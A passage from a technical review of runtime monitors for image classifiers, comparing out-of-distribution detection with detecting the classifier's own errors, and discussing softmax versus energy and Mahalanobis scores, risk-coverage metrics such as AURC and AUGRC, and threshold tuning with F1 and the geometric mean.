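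The novelty result depends even more on the mix of images. If a test set has 10,000 novel images and 10,000 ordinary ones, and the classifier makes 630 errors on the ordinary ones, a perfect detector's recall is 10,000/10,630, or 94%. With the same ordinary images but only 100 novel ones, its recall is 100/730, or 14%, although it lets through the same 630 errors. A median close to 0.93 therefore probably overstates how much such a detector would help a system that rarely encounters novel objects.

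The simulated detector is built to raise no alarm on in-distribution data, so attaching it to LeNet would not have changed the scores on ordinary traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images. All its false alarms fall on shifted or attacked images, so the experiment isolates a loss that better detection cannot remove.

Real detectors add to that loss by raising false alarms on ordinary images, as the 95% convention illustrates. Novel images are the only OOD inputs that can all be rejected without losing any correct labels, but real detectors also reject some images with covariate shift, such as fog or blur. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors on both kinds of image. When the detectors rejected a large proportion of the novel images, they also rejected a large proportion of the shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

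### Why the ranking of monitors changes

OOD scores can misstate how well a monitor catches errors, and they can also mislead when used to choose between monitors. Consider a hypothetical test set with the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 images and the same images brightened by a factor of 2, on which the classifier makes 2,590 errors in total. Monitor A flags 90% of the bright images and 5% of the originals, whether or not the predictions are right. Monitor B flags 70% of wrong predictions and 10% of correct ones, regardless of brightness.

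| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Bright images flagged | 90% | 22% |
| Original images flagged | 5% | 14% |
| Errors caught | 1,796 | 1,813 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 7,704 | 1,741 |

A is an excellent OOD detector, while B is barely better than chance. They catch almost the same number of errors, but A discards more than four times as many correct predictions as B.

Guérin and colleagues looked for such reversals among six published monitors. Two of them, Outside-the-Box and the Mahalanobis monitor, used the network's internal features. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around familiar activations, while the Mahalanobis monitor fits Gaussian distributions to the features and measures how far a new image lies from them. Two others used output scores, one the largest softmax confidence and the other the energy. The last two computed these same scores after applying ReAct, which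 clips the highest values in the network's last hidden layer.

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each pair of monitors checked whether one beat the other consistently across the 54 scenarios. The test was run once with OOD labels as the target and once with the classifier's errors. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for OOD images. The benefit of adding ReAct was also easier to see when the target was errors.

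The test measures how consistently one monitor beats another but gives little information about the size of the gap. The 54 scenarios also share three ID datasets and two network designs, so they are not fully independent. For every monitor except Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold, the researchers used the threshold with the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labelled test data, which the builder of a deployed monitor would not have. The comparison therefore shows each monitor at its best, and a poor threshold could easily change the ranking again.

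A monitor with high recall can also perform poorly overall. Guérin and colleagues describe Outside-the-Box as the most conservative of the six monitors, and a conservative monitor tends to reject more inputs of every kind. To show these extra rejections, an OMS evaluation has to report precision alongside recall, and results on ordinary images separately from those on shifted ones.

### Fitting the monitor to correct predictions only

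If a monitor is meant to recognise errors, its builder should not use errors as examples of safe data. Most builders include them anyway, because they fit the monitor to the whole training set, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* notes that training sets often contain images the classifier gets wrong.

There may be very few misclassified training images. The ResNet in these experiments misclassified 127 of 50,000, about a quarter of one percent. But a box monitor is unusually sensitive to a few odd examples, because the most extreme values set the sides of the box. When Guérin and colleagues projected the network's features onto two dimensions, the correctly classified images of each class formed compact clusters and the misclassified ones were mostly outliers. Excluding the outliers made the boxes much tighter.

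A two-dimensional projection can mislead, so they also ran a direct test. They fitted a simple Outside-the-Box monitor, with one box per class and no clustering, first to all the training data and then only to the correctly classified examples. Across the 54 scenarios, average recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and average precision stayed at 0.68.

Both changes were statistically significant, however, and precision fell, though by too little to show after rounding. Guérin and colleagues are therefore slightly too generous in concluding that the monitor catches more errors without discarding additional valid predictions. Removing examples can only shrink a box or leave it unchanged, so the tighter monitor rejects every image the looser one did, plus some others. If the averages described a single test set with 1,000 errors, the tighter monitor would catch about 20 more errors and raise between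 9 and 26 more false alarms.

That is still a reasonable tradeoff for most safety uses, and it takes almost no effort to try. But the gain is small, and the averages mix ordinary and OOD images, so they do not show how many of the extra false alarms occur on ordinary ones.

### Definitions of OOD that depend on the model

Researchers have disagreed for years about what a detector should do with covariate shift. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work aims to detect new classes, but some studies argue that detectors should also reject covariate-shifted inputs because the shift usually causes a large drop in performance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, instead counts shifted images as in-distribution because a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog.

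Under the benchmark's definition, a perfect detector rejects only novel images, so it never discards a correct prediction. However, it accepts every error caused by the shift, which amounts to 4,480 errors in 10,000 images at brightness factor 3. Changing the definition to reduce these accepted errors makes the detector discard correct predictions.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, proposed to settle the dispute by accepting an example if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and rejecting it if not, whatever the cause of the error. They call this model-specific OOD detection, but in substance it is OMS detection. They point out that each side makes a hidden assumption about the classifier. Rejecting all shifted images and accepting all ordinary ones is ideal only if the classifier gets every shifted image wrong and every ordinary image right, while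 accepting all images of both kinds is ideal only if it gets them all right.

Neither assumption holds for the classifiers they tested. The next table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labels correctly in four collections that depict ImageNet classes differently from ImageNet itself. ResNet50 is a standard network trained on ImageNet. The other two classifiers use CLIP, a model trained on a much more varied collection of images and captions.

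| Shifted images | ResNet50 | CLIP, ResNet50 version | CLIP, large transformer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (collected about a decade later) | 72.4 | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 24.1 | 35.5 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-R (varied artistic styles) | 36.2 | 60.6 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-A (chosen because a classifier failed on them) | 0.0 | 22.8 | 70.7 |

These percentages are also the share of images on which a perfect detector would discard a correct prediction if it counted the whole collection as OOD. On ImageNet-A, it would discard no correct predictions from the standard ResNet50, which gets every image wrong, but more than 70 per 100 images from the large CLIP model. Since the images are the same, no definition of OOD that ignores the classifier can be right for both models.

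A definition based on errors does not provide a way to detect them. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) observes that Averly and Chao's criterion exposes problems in existing methods without providing a solution. That criticism is fair, and Guérin and colleagues say much the same about their own proposal. They describe OOD and OMS as ways to evaluate a monitor, and the same monitor can be evaluated either way.

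More recent evidence suggests that, in medicine too, the unfamiliar inputs a detector recognises best are not always those that most reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, then tested them on photographs with ink marks on the skin, which the training images did not have. They compared how much each ink colour reduced the classifier's accuracy with how well a Mahalanobis detector recognised images with that colour. The correlation was weak, at 0.39, and the estimate is imprecise because there were only a few colours to compare. Purple ink reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, yet the detector was much worse at recognising black ink than red, which is closer to the colour of the lesions.

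### When a correct answer is worth rejecting

Anthony and colleagues conclude that detectors should catch images with these inks because the drop in accuracy matters clinically. Many of the rejected predictions would presumably still be correct, but there are serious arguments for rejecting them anyway, some of them from the researchers who proposed OMS detection.

Three of the four researchers behind the perfect-detector experiment also worked on *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). Dario and colleagues call the model scope "purely theoretical" because identifying it would require the true label and the prediction for every possible input. They treat OOD inputs as threats, meaning inputs that could cause a failure even though many will not, and describe rejecting them as a precautionary principle. In their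 tests on runway images, they use OOD and out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors to complement each other.

A further reason comes from safety engineering, where engineers certify a system for its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that safety claims are conditional on that domain. If engineers tested a landing system only in clear daylight, they have no evidence about its error rate in fog, so they could not have justified relying on its answer there, even if it turned out to be correct.

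A classifier may also be right about an unfamiliar input by luck. In the examples Guérin and colleagues print, the classifier labelled brightened pictures of a truck, a ship and a dog as planes. If it tends to answer "plane" whenever an image is very bright, it will be right about very bright planes mainly because they are bright. It seems wrong to count those answers as part of the model scope and their rejection as a false alarm.

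*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) avoids this problem by redefining the term. It calls an input out-of-model-scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its final stage uses to make the prediction. The system should then discard the prediction, even if it is right. This comes closer to checking whether the prediction was based on good reasons, but it requires engineers to know which internal features count as good reasons.

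Luck probably explains only a small part of the loss in the brightness example. Suppose the classifier either recognises an image or picks one of the ten classes at random. An accuracy of 80.4% at factor 2 then implies that about 218 of the 8,040 correct answers were lucky guesses. At factor 4, about 690 of 3,790 were. Real guesses are less evenly spread, but the classifier likely recognised the image in most of the correct predictions that a perfect detector discards at factor 2.

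Labelled data can also reveal lucky guesses, because a classifier that guesses correctly on one bright image will guess wrongly on others. The monitor can't tell lucky answers from sound ones at runtime, so the builder has to decide whether to reject the whole group. Rejecting all images at factor 4 is worthwhile if an error is more than 1.6 times as harmful as a rejection, which is true of most systems that need a monitor. At factor 2, an error has to be more than 5.1 times as harmful. Precaution is therefore compatible with OMS evaluation, which measures the drawback of rejecting correct answers.

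The argument for precaution is strongest where no labelled errors exist, such as after an unforeseen sensor fault. A monitor that learns only what familiar inputs look like may still react to such a fault, which is a good reason to build one. It is a weaker reason to grade monitors by how many OOD images they flag, because that test also requires OOD images, and once someone has collected images with known labels, it is easy to count the classifier's errors on them. Neither test is possible for faults that nobody has imagined.

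Precaution also doesn't justify false alarms on ordinary inputs. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate on corrupted images partly because such images are rare in practice. But if they are rare, most of a real detector's false alarms will be on ordinary images. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are brightened by a factor of 4, and a detector rejects all of them along with 5% of the 9,900 ordinary ones. It discards 38 correct predictions on bright images, which can be justified as a precaution, but also about 464 on ordinary images.

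## ImageNet-scale tests: scores that spot unfamiliar images but confuse right and wrong answers

A monitor that rejects 5% of ordinary images does little harm if the classifier was wrong about most of them, which depends on how the monitor's score ranks the images. In tests on ImageNet and similar collections, scores built to find unfamiliar images often rank the classifier's errors among its correct answers. Plain softmax confidence usually separates the two better on ordinary images.

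### Answering or abstaining

In selective classification, a system decides for each input whether to deliver the classifier's answer or abstain. The classical version has no OOD inputs, so the only reason to abstain is that the answer may be wrong. C. K. Chow set out the best possible rule in 1970. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is correct, and let *r* and *e* again be the penalties for a rejection and a delivered error. Accepting the answer costs (1 − *p*)*e* on average and rejecting it costs *r*, so the system should reject when

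1 − *p* > *r*/*e*.

If an error is 20 times as harmful as a rejection, the system should reject every answer with less than a 95% chance of being right.

The break-even rule compares the same ratio with a monitor's overall alarm precision, but Chow's rule is stricter because it applies to each image separately. With *e* = 6*r*, a monitor with an alarm precision of 19.7% is worth using, because 19.7% is more than 1/6. It may still reject many images on which the classifier has only a 1% chance of being wrong. Each of those rejections adds a loss of *r* and prevents a loss of only 0.06*r* on average, so Chow's rule would keep those answers.

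A monitor has to estimate *p*, because its true value is unknown at runtime. The largest softmax confidence is a natural estimate. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) explains that training fits the softmax output to the probability of each label given the image. Scores taken from the softmax should therefore be good at separating right from wrong answers on ID images.

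This reasoning fails for novel images. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) proves that a fixed softmax threshold can give arbitrarily bad decisions when a class is missing from the training data. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of showing a frog, 9% a cat and 1% a dog. A classifier that can output only "cat" or "dog" has to split all its confidence between them in the same 9-to-1 ratio, so it gives "cat" 90% confidence even though that answer has only a 9% chance of being correct.

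### Rejecting errors and novel images together

A deployed system benefits if its monitor rejects both novel images and the ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. Xia and Bouganis call this task selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. It amounts to OMS detection without covariate shift, because they count only novel images as OOD. They define the risk as

*R* = (β*W* + (1 − β)*U*) / *C*.

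Here *W* is the share of all inputs that are ID errors the monitor accepts, *U* is the share that are OOD images it accepts, and *C* is the coverage. The builder chooses the weight β, between 0 and 1, to set how bad an accepted ID error is compared with an accepted OOD image. False alarms affect the risk only by reducing *C*, so the risk does not fully reflect the monitor's drawbacks.

The following hypothetical example has 10,000 ID images, of which the classifier gets 9,000 right, and 1,000 OOD images. Two scores, A and B, each sort the images into three bands, and a lower score means an image looks less trustworthy.

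| Images | A: low | A: middle | A: high | B: low | B: middle | B: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, right | 450 | 1,800 | 6,750 | 450 | 1,800 | 6,750 |
| ID, wrong | 500 | 350 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 750 |
| OOD | 600 | 300 | 100 | 600 | 300 | 100 |

The scores differ only on the ID errors. Score A puts half of them in the low band, while B distributes them exactly as it does the correct answers. With either score, a monitor that rejects the low band loses 450 correct answers and catches 600 OOD images, but it catches 500 ID errors with A and only 50 with B. With β = 0.5, the risk is 0.048 for A and 0.068 for B.

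An OOD benchmark would nevertheless rank B higher. Both scores flag the same number of OOD images, but A flags 950 ID images and B flags 500. B has fewer OOD false positives only because it accepts 450 more of the classifier's errors.

The energy score shows how this can happen. Its formula is log Σ exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>), where *z*<sub>j</sub> is the raw score of class *j*, so it depends on how high the raw scores are and hardly at all on whether one class is clearly ahead. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph a raw score of 12 for "husky" and 12 for "wolf", and another photograph 12 for "husky" and 2 for "wolf", with negligible scores for everything else. The first photograph has a softmax confidence of 50% and an energy score of 12.7, while the second has a confidence of over 99.9% and an energy score of 12.0. A monitor that rejects energy scores below 12.3 would therefore reject the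 second photograph, even though the classifier is nearly certain of its answer, and accept the first, where it is evenly split between two classes.

### Seven scores on the same classifier

Xia and Bouganis tested whether real scores behave this way. They trained three network designs, five times each, on ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes. The OOD data were nine collections of novel images, ranging from ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 known ones to medical images and random noise.

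They set each threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of the classifier's correct answers. The FPR95 convention instead sets it to accept 95% of all ID images, whether or not the classifier got them right. The ResNet-50 network misclassified 19.01% of the ordinary test images, so every monitor in the table below discards 405 correct answers per 10,000 such images. The monitors differ in how many failures they catch.

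| Score | OOD images rejected | ID errors caught, of 1,901 | Alarm precision on ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax confidence | 56.8% | 910 | 69% |
| Softmax entropy | 61.8% | 874 | 68% |
| Energy | 64.7% | 574 | 59% |
| ViM | 61.9% | 416 | 51% |
| Gradnorm | 55.6% | 230 | 36% |
| Residual | 21.0% | 67 | 14% |
| Softmax confidence combined with Residual | 65.0% | 911 | 69% |

Softmax entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its confidence over the classes. Residual measures how much of an image's internal features lies outside the main directions in which training images vary. ViM adds Residual to energy, and Gradnorm multiplies a softmax-based score by the overall size of the features.

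Energy rejects more OOD images than softmax confidence does but catches 336 fewer errors on ordinary images. Residual is worse than chance on ordinary images, rejecting 5% of the correct answers but only 3.6% of the wrong ones. A monitor that rejected images at random would have an alarm precision of 19%.

Energy rejects 7.9 more of every 100 OOD images than softmax confidence does, which could make up for the additional ID errors it misses if enough inputs were OOD. The two scores would catch equally many failures in total at about 4,200 OOD images per 10,000 ordinary ones, or 30% of all inputs. If accepting an OOD image is three times as bad as accepting an ID error, that share falls to 12%. Both figures assume that the OOD images resemble the average of the nine test collections, which is unlikely to hold for any particular system.

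The results depend heavily on the kind of novel image. On images from the classes most closely related to the known ones, energy rejected 31.3% and softmax confidence 40.3%, so energy was worse at both tasks. ViM rejected 99.7% of the random-noise images but only 19.7% of those from the closely related classes. When Xia and Bouganis varied the proportion of OOD images and the weight β, energy and ViM could beat softmax confidence by a wide margin on very different images, such as textures and medical scans, but were always worse on the collections most similar to ImageNet-200. Softmax confidence was best whenever ID errors dominated the risk.

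### Adding evidence of unfamiliarity to the softmax score

The last row of the table comes from the combined score that Xia and Bouganis propose, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). It starts from a softmax score *S*<sub>1</sub> and gives a second score *S*<sub>2</sub>, such as Residual, an influence only when the image looks very unusual:

*S* = −(*S*<sub>max</sub> − *S*<sub>1</sub>)(1 + exp(−*b*(*S*<sub>2</sub> − *a*))).

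The first bracket measures the classifier's uncertainty as the gap between *S*<sub>1</sub> and its maximum, which is 1 for softmax confidence. The second bracket multiplies that gap. Xia and Bouganis set *a* to three standard deviations below the mean of *S*<sub>2</sub> on ID data, and *b* to one divided by that standard deviation, so the method needs no OOD data.

For an image with an average *S*<sub>2</sub>, the multiplier is 1.05, and the ranking is almost the same as with softmax alone. The multiplier rises to 2 at three standard deviations below the average and to 8.4 at five. If the classifier is 99% confident about an image five standard deviations below, the multiplier raises the doubt from 0.01 to 0.084. The monitor then treats the image like an average-looking one with a confidence of 92%.

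As intended, SIRC catches as many ID errors as softmax confidence and more OOD images. But random-noise images account for over half of the average gain on OOD images. Without them, the share rejected rises by 3.6 percentage points instead of 8.3, and it does not rise at all for the OOD images most closely related to the known classes. On ordinary images, SIRC's main benefit is avoiding the damage that other OOD scores do, and it does not improve on softmax confidence.

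Narasimhan and colleagues approached the same task from theory. They assign a penalty *c*<sub>in</sub> to rejecting an ID image, *c*<sub>out</sub> to accepting an OOD one and 1 − *c*<sub>in</sub> − *c*<sub>out</sub> to accepting an ID error. The best possible monitor then rejects an image *x* when

(1 − *c*<sub>in</sub> − *c*<sub>out</sub>)(1 − *p*) + *c*<sub>out</sub> × *P*<sub>out</sub>(*x*)/*P*<sub>in</sub>(*x*) > *c*<sub>in</sub>.

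Here *p* is the probability that the answer is right if the image is ID. The ratio *P*<sub>out</sub>(*x*)/*P*<sub>in</sub>(*x*) compares how common images like *x* are in the OOD and ID distributions. With *c*<sub>out</sub> = 0, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. If *c*<sub>in</sub> and *c*<sub>out</sub> sum to 1, errors on ID images carry no penalty and the rule becomes pure OOD detection. SIRC cannot be optimal in general, because it multiplies the two kinds of evidence and the optimal rule adds them.

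A plug-in estimator replaces the unknown quantities in this rule with estimates. One version uses softmax confidence for *p* and an existing OOD score for the ratio. Another learns the ratio from an unlabelled mix of ID and OOD images collected during operation.

Narasimhan and colleagues compared methods by raising the threshold step by step, plotting the risk against the share of inputs rejected and measuring the area under the curve. A smaller area is better. The next table summarises their results for an ImageNet classifier and eight OOD collections, for methods that need no OOD training data. "Feature size" is the sum of the absolute values of the image's internal features.

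| Method | Average area | Collections on which it beats softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.233 | |
| SIRC with feature size | 0.232 | 4 of 8 |
| SIRC with Residual | 0.209 | 7 of 8 |
| Plug-in with feature size | 0.273 | 0 of 8 |
| Plug-in with Residual | 0.208 | 5 of 8 |

The plug-in with feature size did worse than plain softmax on every collection, although it had beaten softmax on all five when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100. The optimal rule performs well only if the estimates inserted into it are accurate, and Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the weak results on some collections to OOD scores that detect little there. SIRC with Residual has almost the same average as the best plug-in and is more dependable, though it lacks the theoretical justification.

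These experiments give more weight to OOD detection than to performance on ordinary images. Half of the test images were OOD, and accepting an OOD image counted three times as much as accepting a misclassified ID image. A system that mostly receives ordinary images would gain less from either method.

### The failure-detection benchmark

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, asked which scores detect a classifier's failures from many causes. Their benchmark covers six image collections, including tissue samples and photographs from wildlife cameras. It includes ordinary test images, digitally corrupted images, and images of unseen varieties of known classes and of novel classes. They compared scores from OOD detection with scores from three other research fields that have much the same goal but rarely test their scores against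 each other.

Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The system accepts the prediction with the highest confidence, then the top two, and so on until it accepts everything. The AURC is the average, across these steps, of the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Lower is better, and the AURC falls if the classifier makes fewer errors or if the confidence score ranks its errors lower.

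None of the published methods beat the softmax baselines across the full range of failures. One baseline was the largest softmax confidence, and the other was a version averaged over 50 runs, each with a random part of the network switched off. The table compares plain softmax with the Mahalanobis monitor, a leading OOD detector at the time. Both use the same vision transformer, a newer kind of network than the ResNets.

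| Test images | Softmax confidence, AURC | Mahalanobis, AURC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 1.42% | 2.14% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.90% | 8.34% |
| CIFAR-100, unseen varieties of known classes | 7.00% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 with novel images from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Wildlife cameras, ordinary | 8.61% | 18.8% |
| House numbers, ordinary | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| House numbers with novel images from CIFAR-10 | 5.27% | 4.88% |

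The Mahalanobis monitor is ahead only in the two rows with novel images. In those tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the classifier's errors on ordinary images to focus on novelty, so ranking such errors too high did not count against the monitor. Its advantage would probably shrink if those errors were left in.

Training a score specifically to recognise errors did not reliably help either. ConfidNet is an extra network that learns to predict the classifier's confidence in the true class. Compared with plain softmax, it halved the AURC on tissue samples but more than doubled it on the ordinary wildlife images, from 6.2% to 14.3%.

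In some earlier comparisons, a rounding problem may have made softmax look worse than it is. When a network is extremely confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic can round the softmax confidence to exactly 1. These predictions then tie, so the monitor can't rank them against each other. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the predictions and reduced the probability that a correct answer ranked above a wrong one from 94.9% to 85.9%. Using 64-bit numbers, or dividing the raw scores by a constant before the softmax, mostly avoids the loss.

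The transformer was much more accurate than the older convolutional networks on most datasets, but its confidence scores were only about as good as theirs at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, errors fell from 2,674 to 838 per 10,000 images. A monitor therefore has fewer errors to catch when the classifier is better, but those errors are not much easier to recognise.

All the networks in these experiments are older than the vision models of 2025 and 2026. Larger, more varied training data could change how the scores compare, so the ranking in the tables is weak evidence about current models. The problem should persist, however, because a score that ignores how close the top classes are gives little information about whether the classifier chose the right one.

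### A fault in the area under the curve

The AURC can give a better score to a classifier that makes more errors and also ranks them worse. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) traces this fault to dividing by the number of accepted predictions at each step. An error ranked first makes up 100% of the accepted predictions at the first step, 50% at the second and 33% at the third.

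They replace the share of accepted predictions that are wrong with the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted, a quantity they call the generalized risk. The average over all steps is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). In a ranking of *N* predictions, an error at position *k* adds

(1/*N*)(1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*N*)

to the AURC, and (*N* − *k* + 1)/*N*² to the AUGRC. The appendix prints −1 instead of +1 in the last formula, evidently a slip, since it would give the lowest-ranked error a negative weight.

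As a small example, two hypothetical classifiers each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident.

| | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Right–wrong pairs in the correct order | 50% | 43% |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC | 0.110 | 0.180 |

X is more accurate and has the better ranking, but Y has the lower (better) AURC. X's first-ranked answer is wrong, and that one error contributes 0.293 of X's AURC of 0.303. The AUGRC correctly puts X ahead.

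The distortion grows with the size of the test set. With 10,000 predictions, an error ranked first counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle under the AURC, but only twice as much under the AUGRC. Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 where the AURC gave the better score to the worse of two systems because of a few errors at the top of the ranking. Many of the images that caused such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the AURC partly penalised classifiers for mistakes in the test set.

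When they reanalysed the failure-detection benchmark with the AUGRC, the three best methods changed on five of the six ordinary test sets. The result for plain softmax largely held. No method beat it consistently across all experiments, although averaging over many runs improved it in most settings. Softmax confidence was still better than the largest raw score on five of the ordinary test sets and tied with it on the sixth. On the wildlife images, for example, the AUGRC was 4.8% for softmax and 6.0% for the largest raw score. Narasimhan and colleagues also divide by the number of accepted predictions when calculating their areas, so those results may have the same fault, but the fixed-threshold results on ImageNet-200 do not.

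Even the corrected area poorly predicts performance in a particular deployment, because it averages over every possible coverage. A landing system that has to answer on 95% of images gains nothing from a good ranking at 20% coverage. For such cases, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant range of coverage.

### Accuracy lost during training

All the scores in the ImageNet-200 table use an already trained classifier, so they cannot change its answers. Other methods train the classifier differently to make OOD inputs easier to detect. That change in training can turn correct answers into errors, even before the monitor rejects anything.

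*OpenOOD v1.5* reports the accuracy of such classifiers on ordinary images. The following table gives results for ImageNet-200 with a ResNet-18 network. The last two columns show the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen ID image. Guessing would give 50%. "Near" collections are harder to tell from the ID images than "far" ones.

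| Training method | Accuracy on ID images | Extra errors per 10,000 | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with softmax confidence | 86.37% | | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Rotation prediction | 86.37% | 0 | 81.6% | 92.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 85.82% | 55 | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Generalized ODIN | 84.56% | 181 | 77.3% | 92.3% |
| ARPL | 83.95% | 242 | 82.0% | 89.2% |
| UDG | 68.11% | 1,826 | 74.3% | 82.1% |

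Rotation prediction trains the network to recognise how far an image has been turned, alongside its usual task. Outlier Exposure adds images from other classes to the training data and trains the network to be uncertain about them. ARPL learns a representation of what lies outside each known class, and UDG groups unlabelled images during training.

A large loss of accuracy did not lead to better detection. UDG made 1,826 more errors per 10,000 images than standard training and was much worse at detecting OOD images. Rotation prediction improved far-OOD detection without reducing accuracy. CSI, a method that compares altered copies of each image, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.25% to 61.60%. Losses this large may partly reflect training settings that did not suit the method. Differences of a few tenths of a point are within the expected variation between training runs.

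These extra errors are more serious than the same number of false alarms. A false alarm adds a loss of *r*, but a new error adds a loss of *e* if the monitor accepts it. The extra errors are also easy to overlook if an engineer compares the monitored system only with its own retrained classifier, because that baseline has already lost the accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues point out that retraining also changes which predictions are errors. A method that adds many obvious errors can score well at detecting errors while making the system worse. The fair comparison is with the classifier the engineer would have used without a monitor.

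Detection and accuracy can also improve together. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised accuracy on the full ImageNet from 76.18% to 77.63%. The AUROC of softmax confidence also rose, from 76.0% to 77.5% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 86.7% on far-OOD images. By contrast, StyleAugment, which changes the visual style of training images, lowered accuracy to 74.68%.

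*OpenOOD v1.5* defines covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, so it also has a "full-spectrum" test that includes them. This test adds corrupted images, artistic renderings and a newly collected ImageNet test set to the ordinary ID images, and keeps the same OOD collections. A detector loses points for flagging the shifted images, which the standard test does not contain. All current methods did considerably worse on this test than on the standard one, although some of the altered training images helped here too.

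The test does not check whether the classifier labels the shifted images correctly, so a detector with a perfect score would still accept every shifted image that the classifier mislabels.

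## Choosing the threshold: how a usable score becomes a monitor that rejects too much

A monitor can reject a third of a classifier's correct predictions even when its score ranks most errors as more suspicious than most correct predictions. How many it rejects depends on the threshold. Many published comparisons don't set one and instead report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve shows the share of errors and the share of correct predictions that the monitor would reject at one threshold. The area summarises the whole curve, including thresholds that nobody would deploy.

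In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas, Guiochet and Guérin describe a Mahalanobis monitor for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The monitor has an AUROC of 0.848 on test data that include ordinary images and images from FGSM, an attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's loss. It rejects 16% of the correct predictions at one of the thresholds they tried and 45% at another. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds because the monitor's scores don't change. *OOD-RL-Bench* reports a related problem in reinforcement learning, where AUROC, false alarms at a fixed threshold and detection delay can each rank a different detector first when the anomalies are complex.

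### Four sets of tuning data

To tune a threshold, a builder needs images on which the classifier's mistakes are known. The builder sorts the images' suspicion scores, tries a threshold at each position in the list and keeps the one that does best on a chosen measure. Dang and colleagues asked which images to use, given that a monitor is supposed to protect against unforeseen problems.

They tested 24 monitors by attaching each of four scores (softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box) to each of six classifiers, which were between 73% and 93% accurate on ordinary images. They used the same nine threats as for the simulated perfect detector, a mix of novel images, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. With each threat in turn as the target, they evaluated the monitors on half of the ordinary test images and half of the target threat's images. They used four versions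 of the tuning data.

| Tuning data | Contents | What the builder knows |
|---|---|---|
| ID | The other half of the ordinary images | Nothing about the threat |
| ID+T | The same, plus the other half of the target threat | The threat, perhaps from a safety analysis |
| ID+O | Ordinary images plus the eight other threats | Only generic threats |
| ID+T+O | Ordinary images plus all nine threats | The threat, among many others |

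With 24 monitors, nine threats and four tuning sets, there were 864 experiments.

### Why F1 can favour rejecting everything

Dang and colleagues first chose the threshold with the best F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts rejected errors, FP false alarms and FN missed errors. In 116 of the 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every image in the evaluation data.

The F1 formula leaves out the correct predictions that the monitor accepts, so a monitor that rejects everything scores very well if most of the tuning data are errors. Suppose the tuning data contain 9,000 wrong predictions and 1,000 correct ones. Rejecting everything gives an F1 of 18,000/19,000, or 0.947. A far more useful threshold, which catches 85% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct predictions, gives 15,300/16,750, or 0.913, so the search selects the threshold that rejects everything.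 On 10,000 ordinary images with a 93% accurate classifier, the monitor would then discard all 9,300 correct predictions.

Dang and colleagues blame this imbalance, which is greatest in the tuning sets with many threats. They do not say which sets produced the 116 cases, but one of their comparisons supports the explanation. When they balanced the data, the monitors accepted more correct predictions with the ID+O and ID+T+O tuning sets, and fewer with ID and ID+T.

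Balancing was one of two remedies they tried. It over-samples the rarer kind of prediction, repeating examples until right and wrong ones are roughly equal in number, and then maximises F1. The other replaces F1 with the geometric mean,

g-mean = √(recall × specificity).

Specificity is the share of correct predictions the monitor accepts, so a monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of 0 and therefore a geometric mean of 0. With all four tuning sets, thresholds chosen with over-sampled F1 caught more errors than those chosen with the geometric mean, but also gave more false alarms.

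### Knowing the threat, and guessing at it

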